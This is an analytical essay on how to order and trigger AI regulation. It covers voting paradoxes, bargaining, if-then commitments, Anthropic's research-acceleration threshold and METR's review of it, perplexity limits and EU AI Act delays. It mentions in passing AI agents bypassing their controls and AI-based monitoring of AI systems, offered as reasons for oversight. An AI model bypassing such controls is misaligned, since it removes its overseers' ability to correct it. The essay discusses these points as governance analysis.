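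Whistleblower protection is probably easier to agree on. Staff may know that their company ignored a failed safety test or sold a product it knew to be biased, and both camps want them to be free to report it without losing their jobs. The measure needs few officials and doesn't compete for scarce testers. The main difficulty is deciding which reports to protect. A law that protected only reports of illegal conduct would do more about present harms, because fraud and discrimination are already illegal, while training a more capable model with poor safeguards may be lawful. Adding "serious danger to the public" would address more of the other camp's concerns, though lawyers would argue about what counts as serious. The camps may also differ over staff who go to the press. A journalist can pursue a story that a regulator has ignored, but publishing the details of a dangerous capability could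 help someone use it.

### Whether a shared step uses up the moment

Measures that everyone accepts tend to be mild, and critics of this approach worry that passing them will use up attention that could have produced something stronger. Legislators who have just voted for a reporting law may feel that they have dealt with AI for a few years. Stix and Maas themselves raise a similar concern, that by settling quickly on one policy, the camps might cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer a better one. They also believe the opportunity to shape AI policy is closing as public perceptions and commercial interests harden, which makes a wasted year more damaging.

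Supporters reply that a first step makes later ones easier. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025), a proposal for democratic oversight of language models, argues that visible early successes build coalitions and that regulators acquire technical skill by doing the work. Its plan takes six years to go from pilot projects in cities to mandatory rules for most risky uses. The history of nuclear arms control partly supports this. The ambitious Baruch Plan for international control of atomic weapons failed in 1946, and the much narrower missile treaty succeeded in 1972. But that took 26 years, and some people think there is less time than that for AI.

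An invented example shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose a strong law would prevent 100 units of harm and has a 10% chance of passing in each of two legislative sessions. A shared measure would prevent 15 units and has a 60% chance of passing. Trying for the strong law twice gives a 19% chance of getting it, which is worth 19 units on average. Trying for the shared measure first and the strong law second is worth 9 + 10, which is also 19. If going for the shared measure first raises the strong law's later chance to 15%, that plan is worth 24, and if it lowers the chance to 5%, the plan is worth only 14. (This ignores the benefit of getting either law a session earlier.)

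The argument is therefore mostly about how the first step affects the second, which the people designing the first step can partly control. For instance, they could have incident reports sent to the office that would later approve models.

### A vote that goes in a circle

Sometimes no measure suits everyone. Suppose three groups of equal size must choose among fraud rules (F), job support for people whose work AI replaces (J), and a requirement that developers get approval before release (A).

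| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | F | J | A |
| Group two | J | A | F |
| Group three | A | F | J |

Groups one and three prefer F to J, so F beats J by two votes to one. Groups one and two prefer J to A, so J beats A. Groups two and three prefer A to F, so A beats F. Each measure loses to another, although every group has a consistent ranking.

Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the winner, because the measure left out of the first vote always wins. If the first vote is between F and J, F wins and then loses to A. If it is between J and A, J wins and then loses to F. If it is between A and F, A wins and then loses to J.

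Voters can manipulate the result too. When the first vote is between F and J, group one votes for F, its favourite, and ends up with A, its last choice. If it votes for J instead, J wins the first vote and beats A in the second, so group one gets its second choice.

Cycles like this are unusual. If three groups ranked three measures at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%, would produce one. A cycle is impossible if everyone arranges the measures along the same line, say from least to most demanding, and prefers those closer to their favourite. But disputes about AI don't fit neatly on one line, because people disagree about whom to protect as well as how much to demand.

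The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a cleverer voting method can't remove the underlying problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out his conditions for a method that combines individual rankings into a group ranking:

- It must work whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must too.
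- No single person's preferences may always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

Each condition seems reasonable, but no method that gives a consistent ranking can meet all of them, except in very simple cases such as a choice between two options.

Majority voting fails in the example because it gives no consistent ranking. A points system gives one but breaks the last condition. If each group awards two points to its first choice and one to its second, all three measures tie on three points. If the committee then removes job support and each group gives one point to whichever remaining measure it prefers, A beats F by two points to one, though no group has changed its mind about either.

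Arrow's theorem means that a planner can't defend an order of measures just by pointing out that a fair vote produced it, because another fair method might have produced a different one. The theorem doesn't make group decisions impossible or all methods equally bad.

### Scores, shares and bargains

Rankings don't record how strongly people prefer one measure to another. Weighted scoring includes this by having each group score every measure, here from 0 to 10, and adding up the scores.

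| Measure (invented scores) | Group one | Group two | Group three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud rules (F) | 10 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| Job support (J) | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Approval (A) | 0 | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Approval wins, largely because group two likes it almost as much as its favourite. But like minimax regret, this method needs scores in a common unit and rewards exaggeration. If group one raises its score for job support from 6 to 10, job support wins by 20 to 18. Counting group one's scores double, perhaps because its members have already suffered harm, would also change the result, putting fraud rules first with 24.

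The groups could instead divide the budget in proportion to their support, giving each measure a third. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) considers a similar arrangement for a person torn between moral theories. Each theory gets a share of her resources that matches her confidence in it, and the theories then bargain as if they were agents. Dividing the budget protects minorities and avoids the cycle, because the groups don't need to pick a single winner. It works for research grants and inspections, which an agency can fund in almost any amount, but not for a ban, because a developer is either allowed to release a model or not. When one team must do everything, splitting its time also delays the first measures without finishing the last one any sooner.

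Bargaining over a package can do better when the groups care most about different things. The mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the option with the largest product of gains, measuring each side's gain from what it would get if the talks failed. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies this rule to conflicting moral theories. In one of its examples, one option is worth 1 to the first side and 0 to the second, another is worth the reverse, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to each. If failure is worth 0 to both sides, the compromise has a product of 0.49. A coin toss between the two extremes is worth 0.5 to each side on average, so its product is 0.25. The compromise also wins under a weighted version of the rule that gives one side 70% of the weight.

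The result changes if one side would do fairly well without a deal. Suppose it would get 0.6. The compromise is then only 0.1 better for that side, and the largest product of gains comes from a mixture worth 0.8 to it and about 0.47 to the other side. In AI policy, people who put present harms first can fall back on existing consumer and discrimination law if talks fail. People who expect a catastrophe soon have much less to fall back on, so they would probably have to concede more. A company that wants no new rules has the strongest position, because it gets that outcome if talks fail.

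The package may also harm people outside the talks. For example, the drafts in Congress that would override some state AI laws could harm consumers and children.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, combine bargaining with voting. They imagine that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right has a *moral parliament* in her head, where each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it. The delegates trade votes and propose compromises, then vote. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats can't ignore the other 49%, who could still win.

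Newberry and Ord give the example of a woman called Kira choosing dinner. Of all the delegates, 60% object to pork pie, including 10% who represent a theory that also strongly opposes clams. They expect the delegates to settle on lentil curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes.

The scores for F, J and A show why a lottery encourages compromise. If every group votes for its favourite, each measure has a one-in-three chance, and the lottery is worth an average of 5.3 to group one, 6 to group two and 4.7 to group three. A package worth 7 to every group would be better for all of them. But if one group broke the deal and voted for its favourite while the others supported the package, it would get 8 on average, so the deal would need some way to hold the groups to their promises.

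Few real parliaments would accept a lottery that might pick a measure almost nobody wants. Newberry and Ord suggest letting the delegates bargain as if a lottery will follow, then choosing the option with the most votes. Real delegates, unlike imaginary ones, would soon notice the trick. A moral parliament that decides one question at a time can also run into the same cycle as F, J and A. Deciding everything at once would avoid this problem but would be far too complicated. A staged plan is a reasonable middle course, because it lets groups trade over several measures without settling every future question.

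### Asking the public

Most proposals for ordering AI measures come from experts, officials and campaigners. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an early attempt to include the public. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans, recruited to match the population in age, gender, income and region, judged statements about what would make AI safe for the public. They chose between two at a time and could add their own. The organisers supplied 92 statements and participants added 44. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond, and six participants later met its staff.

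The participants cared more about good oversight than about any particular danger. Oversight, understanding and governance came top of 15 categories. Misuse was the highest-ranked kind of risk, and fear of excessive regulation came last. The most popular statement was that people should fully understand AI models, and that overreliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". The experts in the 2025 Delphi study ranked overreliance only 20th of 24 risks by severity.

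These results suggest that many people would support monitoring or reporting without first ranking the harms. But it is easy to favour "sufficient regulations" when nobody has said what those regulations would require. The organisers also removed statements they couldn't act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all, so someone who wanted a complete halt would have struggled to vote for one.

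In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used public opinion to compare measures rather than harms. They studied political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism caused by generative AI in the media. In earlier work, members of the public read short stories about these harms, suggested measures against them, and rated how far they agreed with each measure and how high a priority it was. For political manipulation alone they suggested 31 measures, which can be combined in more than two billion ways.

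Nobody could ask people about all of those, so the researchers used a language model to rewrite each story as if a set of measures were in force. The model then estimated how severe people would find the harm in the old and new versions, and how many people it would affect. A search program kept the better sets, combined them, made small random changes and tried again. In simplified form, each set's score was

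score = *α* × (harm reduced) − *β* × (cost) + *γ* × (public support),

where the three weights add up to 1. Changing the weights changed the answer considerably.

| What the score counted | Average number of measures chosen | Average fall in severity (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Harm reduction and cost, equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm reduction, cost and public support, equally | 1 | 1.28 |

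With all three factors weighted equally, the program usually chose one or two popular measures of low or moderate cost, much as critics of shared first steps would predict. But this is partly because the formula adds up the measures' costs and averages their support, so a second popular measure raises the cost without raising the support. The middle row is more encouraging. Three measures of low or moderate cost achieved 95% of the reduction that 11 did, so an undemanding list can still be effective, at least for these harms.

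In two-thirds of the runs that ignored cost, the program chose at least one measure that the experts considered unworkable, such as making it illegal to misrepresent facts with AI. When Barnett and colleagues combined all three harms and weighted the factors equally, most of the chosen measures came from the list for political manipulation and only two from the list for unemployment. A harm that needs specialised remedies can easily end up with few measures when harms are scored together.

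The language model's severity ratings matched average human ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. But the human raters hardly agreed with one another: across 234 stories, their agreement averaged 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The averages therefore hide the kind of disagreement that a staged plan has to withstand. The raters were also not a representative sample, the researchers estimated the costs themselves, and a less alarming story does not necessarily mean less harm. The method could help a committee find combinations worth discussing, which is how Barnett and colleagues recommend using it.

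### When affected communities disagree

Sahoo and Chhawacharia would give particular weight to the people AI harms directly. Under their proposal, seven groups, including regulators, companies, researchers and affected communities, help decide how severe an AI incident is. If their assessments differ widely, the groups explain their reasons to one another and check how much different weights would change the score. If they still can't agree, the decision defaults to the "most protective assessment from directly affected communities".

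This rule is sensible when a community is united. Families wrongly accused of fraud by a benefits system know things about its effects that the supplier's tests may miss, and pausing the system by mistake might do less damage than another year of false accusations.

Defaulting to the most protective assessment works badly when two affected communities want opposite things. Older people who have lost their savings to a cloned voice may want a ban on voice cloning, while people who are losing their speech to motor neurone disease can use the same technology to keep speaking in something like their own voice. If "protective" means protecting people from the product, the default favours the fraud victims and gives no weight to what the patients would lose. If it means protecting people from any serious loss, each community has its own most protective assessment, and the rule provides no way to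 choose between them. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that they have no settled way to choose a community's representatives or resolve fundamental conflicts over values.

A better answer for voice cloning might be to let clinics offer it to patients and stop banks from accepting a voice as proof of identity. Neither community would necessarily have asked for that combination at the start. They would be more likely to find it by bargaining, but the side the default favours has little reason to bargain.

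The default could also tilt the order of measures towards present harms. Fraud victims and benefit claimants are identifiable people who can send someone to a meeting. An engineered pandemic could kill almost anyone, so no particular community can speak for its victims. People who put present harms first may think this is right because those who have already suffered have a special claim, but people who put catastrophe first would have good reason to reject the procedure before anyone voted.

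## Letting evidence decide when the next stage begins

People who can't agree whether a harm is coming can sometimes agree on what to do if it starts to appear. They can set a *trigger* in advance, an observable event or test result that brings the next measure into force. Each side can accept this while expecting a different outcome.

Suppose, with invented figures, that requiring approval for powerful models would delay products, at a loss to society of 20 units, but would prevent 100 units of harm if models became able to help a novice make a biological weapon. One official thinks there is a 60% chance that models will gain this ability, and another thinks the chance is 2%. They could require approval now, or they could spend 1 unit testing models and require approval only if one turns out to have that ability.

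| Plan | Value if the chance is 60% | Value if the chance is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval now | 40 | −18 |
| Wait for the trigger, and approval arrives in time | 47 | 0.6 |
| Wait for the trigger, and approval arrives too late to prevent half the harm | 17 | −0.4 |

The officials disagree about requiring approval now, but both benefit from a trigger that would introduce it in time, because society then bears the burden of approval only if approval is needed. If the trigger would introduce approval too late, they no longer agree on using one, because the first official would rather act now and the second would rather do nothing.

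### What a trigger needs

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea for AI in 2023, calls this an *if-then commitment* in a primer published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Under this commitment, if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they aren't ready. A company can make the commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can enforce it. To work, it needs a sign that triggers it, a way to measure that sign, someone to decide whether it has appeared, a governance measure that is ready to start, and a deadline.

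In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model that can advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might deserve commitments to act if a model develops them. Triggers can also address present harms. For example, a benefits agency could promise to suspend its software if monthly checks find that it wrongly refuses more than 1% of claims.

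Checking refused claims is fairly easy, but measuring how much a model would help someone make a weapon is hard. In the ideal experiment, determined novices would get basic equipment and access to the model, then try to make the weapon. Nobody can run it, because success would mean producing the weapon. Researchers can substitute a harmless microbe that is similarly difficult to work with, but such trials are slow and expensive. Developers therefore mostly use quicker tests that are easier than the real task, such as biology questions. A model that does badly on these probably couldn't replace an expert adviser, but doing well doesn't show that it could. Poor prompting can also hide an ability, and a model that has memorised similar questions can look more capable than it is.

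Surveys can't replace good tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a February report by Anthropic on the dangers of automating AI research. METR found that a survey about how people used the models provided little evidence of the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) notes that current tests often fail to predict AI's real-world performance, and argues that better tests could help governments decide faster.

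Someone then has to interpret the results. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the US government's testing centre evaluate the most capable models before release, once the centre has the staff and expertise. The centre would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then make its own decision. Publicity might restrain a company that values its reputation, but a bad result would not by itself require any safeguard.

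The deadline in OpenAI's proposal favours release. If the centre doesn't finish its test on time, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer may release the model without penalty. This would stop a slow office from holding up useful products indefinitely, but the centre has so little money that it could well miss deadlines. If the rule instead kept the model back until the test was finished, a slow test would delay the developer's release.

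The remaining part is the measure itself. In Karnofsky's example, a developer may release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet these conditions shouldn't keep the model. Choosing the safeguards early lets a company hire people before it needs them. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards to apply to which capabilities. That postpones part of the argument over safeguards until the company has a finished model it wants to sell.

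### Adaptive pathways

Water planners face a similar problem. They don't know how far the sea will rise, and a barrier built for the worst forecast could waste a lot of money. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for planning under such uncertainty. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, such as a sea level that the existing dikes can't withstand. They then draw the possible sequences of measures like a metro map, showing where they could switch from one sequence to another. Finally, they choose what to monitor and set triggers early enough to build the next measure before the current one fails.

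Britain's Environment Agency plans London's tidal defences in much this way. It intends to choose an option for the future of the Thames Barrier by 2040 and have it working by 2070, which allows 30 years for design and construction.

An if-then commitment usually covers one danger and one response, whereas a pathway connects several measures and treats the failure of one as a reason to start the next. For instance, banks might begin by warning customers about cloned voices and switch to delaying large transfers if losses keep rising. A plan for AI agents could start with incident reporting, add compulsory tests once a set number of agents have bypassed their controls, and require approval before release if developers can't fix the failures those tests find.

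Early steps in a pathway should keep later steps possible. For harms that are hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference advises setting capability thresholds in advance, but a threshold is of little use if the developer has already published the model's weights.

The method is harder to apply to AI than to water planning. Planners have long records of sea level, but AI developers have little comparable data. Developers can also change how they train a model to avoid crossing a particular threshold.

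### Whether the warning comes in time

A trigger can prevent a harm only if

time from sign to harm > detection delay + lead time,

where *detection delay* is the time between the sign first appearing and the decision-maker confirming it. Suppose testers take 3 months to confirm that a model has a dangerous ability, the government takes 12 months to put approval in force, and an attack occurs 9 months after the ability first appears. Approval arrives in month 15, so the trigger is 6 months too late.

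Faster testing alone can't solve this, because approval would arrive in month 12 even if testers recognised the ability on the first day. But if the legislature had already passed the law and the agency had hired its examiners, perhaps only 5 months of work would remain after the trigger. Approval would then arrive in month 8, a month before the attack. This is a good argument for doing the preparation in the first stage, although the official who puts the danger at 2% would expect most of it to go to waste.

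The government could also choose an earlier sign. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by starting safeguards when a dangerous capability appears near in tests, before it is clearly present. In the example, a sign that appeared 7 months earlier would leave a month to spare, but it would cause more false alarms because some models that showed the sign would never become dangerous. With approval costing 20 units and preventing 100, acting on an alarm is worthwhile if more than one alarm in five is genuine.

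A government can at least partly control the detection delay and the lead time. Most countries still need to improve detection a lot. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Nobody knows in advance how much time will pass between the sign and the harm, and that time can shrink. If the sign came 18 months before the attack, the original trigger would work with 3 months to spare. If AI progress then doubled in speed and cut the warning to 9 months, the trigger would fail, even though the testers and the government were working as fast as before. A plan that relies on triggers therefore needs to monitor the pace of AI research as well as the abilities of individual models.

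### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic has a trigger for that pace in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safeguards to what AI can do. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company can reach the threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says does not seem close. The second is to make two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, so extra staff or chips alone wouldn't be enough, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further if it continues.

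On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing to US financial regulators that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

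A good reason to act on expectations is that by the time test scores show faster progress, researchers have already done the work that produced it. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before. A forecast can cut the detection delay to zero or below, because the company can act before faster progress shows up in test scores.

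But if a trigger depends on a forecast, people will still have the argument it was supposed to avoid. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when it expects it, so people outside the company have to trust its judgement. An equally honest company with a different forecast might have decided it hadn't met the same threshold.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team from METR studied the acceleration that has already occurred, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team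 analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Many of the tasks had clear answers, so the speed-up might be smaller for messier work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed up their work. That danger is real, but the redactions mean outsiders can check only part of the case. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

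Whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July depended on a very small difference. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the October assessment that the threshold did look crossed.

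An uncertainty range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Measurement may also get worse. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. A trigger that started some safeguards at 1.5 and others at 2 would reduce the effect of a small measurement error.

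Anthropic was also less definite about what should follow. Its policy includes plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems, and do more security research and alignment tests. But in the November filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The company therefore defined the threshold fairly carefully, but it decides for itself when the threshold has been met and still has to work out part of the response. Even so, it told the public that it had met the threshold and gave outside evaluators unusual access, which is more than a vague promise to act responsibly would have required.

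### A common limit for several developers

A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposed a measure that developers could compare with one another and use to set shared safety standards. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*),

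where *N* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and the sum covers all *N* tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of this figure, which they call *loss*.

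*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal in which developers would each adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone, and would then move on to the next limit. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, presented the idea as a way to develop the safety standards that companies had promised under the White House Accord. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous could accept such limits if they agree that monitoring should keep up with capability.

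Loss has some advantages as a sign. It doesn't depend on a particular test that models will soon master. Researchers can also use it to forecast how strong a model will be after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers could therefore get a warning before they finish the model.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it alone. Loss misses much of what makes models capable because it ignores *reinforcement learning*, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code by rewarding good results. Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the wait to find better training methods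 and then move faster once past the limit.

OpenAI's models support the first objection. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the published perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity might have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models. Mowshowitz also warns that developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so the same score can mean different things at different companies.

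A limit with these gaps could still provide more time to respond. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, freezing perplexity would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. In the earlier example, slowing progress to 52% would extend the 9 months of warning to about 17, enough for a response that takes 15. Slowing it to 75% would extend the warning to only 12 months, and the trigger would still come too late. Ivanov cautions that the estimate may not apply to the leading companies, especially if a cap made them put all their effort into other methods.

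Using several measures would make a limit harder to evade. Lorica would track the share of model development done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring these systems, as closely as the usual performance scores. Both are more closely related to loss of control than perplexity is, but they are harder to express as a single number. OpenAI wrote in June that policymakers had no reliable way to measure progress towards self-improving AI.

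The proposal also leaves open who would check the measurements and decide whether a company had reached a milestone. If each developer decides for itself, the limits will be weakest at the companies most eager to cross them. OpenAI had argued in its June proposal that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI. An independent assessor could apply that principle to perplexity limits, but would need access to unreleased models and figures that companies prefer to keep secret.

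### How much evidence to require first

Setting any trigger means deciding how much evidence justifies regulation. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani and colleagues argue that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They favour testing before release, more openness from developers, monitoring after release, and legal protection for independent researchers. On this view, governments should use such measures to learn about the risks, so that any later restrictions are more likely to work.

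In an earlier proposal, many of the same researchers called for a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. Transformer noted in 2024 that this closely resembled if-then commitments. Someone who wants evidence before regulation can support such a trigger because it requires the government to wait for evidence and then to act once it arrives.

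Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more worried about waiting too long for evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they agree that evidence is essential but argue that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because harms that are new, hard to measure or slow to appear would seldom meet it. They also note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They conclude that regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks, and they list 15 goals for doing so.

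Both positions support rules that make companies reveal more. They differ mainly in emphasis, and the practical question is what governments should do while the evidence is missing. Waiting is less dangerous for a product that is easy to withdraw than for one that could do irreversible harm. The tobacco comparison has limits, because doctors had already linked smoking to many deaths by the 1960s, whereas an AI catastrophe has not occurred. A company's interest in delay is a reason to examine its arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that every request for evidence is a stalling tactic.

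Companies also hold much of the evidence governments would need. Anthropic's redactions are one example, and the records from hiring software are another. A rejected applicant can't see how the software treated thousands of other people, so she can't show a pattern of discrimination unless the employer or supplier releases the data. If the government waits for her to prove discrimination before it acts, the company benefits from withholding its records.

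A trigger can remove that advantage if missing evidence also sets it off. For example, a law could require an employer to stop using hiring software if the employer hasn't provided the data for an independent audit within six months. A developer could similarly have to delay releasing a model if it refused to let assessors test the model. This would be unfair if the government asked for tests that didn't exist yet or audits that small firms couldn't afford, so the trigger should depend on evidence a company could reasonably produce.

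### Which disagreements a trigger can settle

Disputes about whether and when a harm will come are the easiest to settle this way. Kokotajlo would expect to need safeguards for fully automated AI research around 2028, and Narayanan and Kapoor much later, but all three could support the same safeguards. Preparation could go ahead while they argued about the date, as long as all three agreed on which sign to watch for and what should follow it.

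A trigger is less useful when people disagree about whether the measure would work. A plan can include a second trigger that ends or changes the measure if it fails, but this is practical only where results are easy to measure, as with fraud rules.

Moral disagreements affect where people set the trigger. If requiring approval causes 20 units of harm and prevents 100 when a model is dangerous, it is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds 20%. Someone who gives full weight to future generations might count the prevented harm as 1,000 and require approval above 2%. Someone who gives double weight to patients waiting for new medicines might count the harm caused by approval as 40 and require it only above 40%. If a test showed a 10% chance of danger and all three accepted the result, only the person who gives full weight to future generations would require approval. A more accurate test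 could change the 10%, but it wouldn't settle how much weight to give future people or patients.

Some people would also object to making certain measures conditional at all. Someone who believes the state must repair its own wrongs first would reject a plan that made compensation wait for a trigger, even if the trigger worked perfectly. Someone who thinks no company has the right to risk everyone's life would reject a plan that let developers continue until a test showed they were close to the danger.

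## What happened to staged laws and commitments

The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages on fixed dates, whatever the evidence shows. Lawmakers adopted it in 2024 and rewrote its timetable in July 2026, a few days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six AI companies signed in September 2026, had no dates until December. Neither sequence is complete, but lawmakers have already delayed the parts of the AI Act that people worried about present harms had most to gain from.

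### The AI Act's two timetables

The EU AI Act's bans applied first, in February 2025, followed by the duties for general-purpose models that August. Most of the other rules were due to apply in August 2026, including those for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to follow in August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then changed several dates and added two bans.

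| Measure | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to fine makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
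| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, schools and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation's two main reasons for moving the high-risk dates are accurate: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one that August, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. In an open letter, EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025), 31 civil society groups complained that almost no national governments had named their authorities by the deadline for doing so.

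The high-risk rules were therefore delayed because the things they depended on weren't ready, even though the rules were already law. The rules for general-purpose models depended on less. The Commission still hasn't requested standards for them and points companies to a code of practice instead. Its AI Office enforces them, so enforcement didn't have to wait for 27 governments.

The EU kept the dates for its rules on the most capable models but delayed its rules on hiring software. This doesn't necessarily mean it ranked catastrophe above discrimination, because the rules that kept their dates had fewer prerequisites. To start the high-risk rules on time, the EU would have had to treat the standards and authorities they depended on as first-stage measures too, and give both enough money and staff.

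### Who asked for the delay and who opposed it

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Euronews (2025) reported that they wanted it for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission was not yet willing to grant a general grace period.

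That changed within months. In November, CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* reported that both governments wanted to delay the high-risk rules by 12 months. *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) described the Commission preparing to ease the rules with French and German backing. The final delay for high-risk uses was 16 months, longer than the two governments had requested but shorter than the companies had. The companies got no pause for general-purpose models.

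The Commission first proposed something close to a trigger. The high-risk rules would start six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, or on a final deadline if that came first. According to the news site PPC Land, the European Parliament's committees rejected this in March 2026, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions, because it left companies and the public too uncertain. They asked for fixed dates instead.

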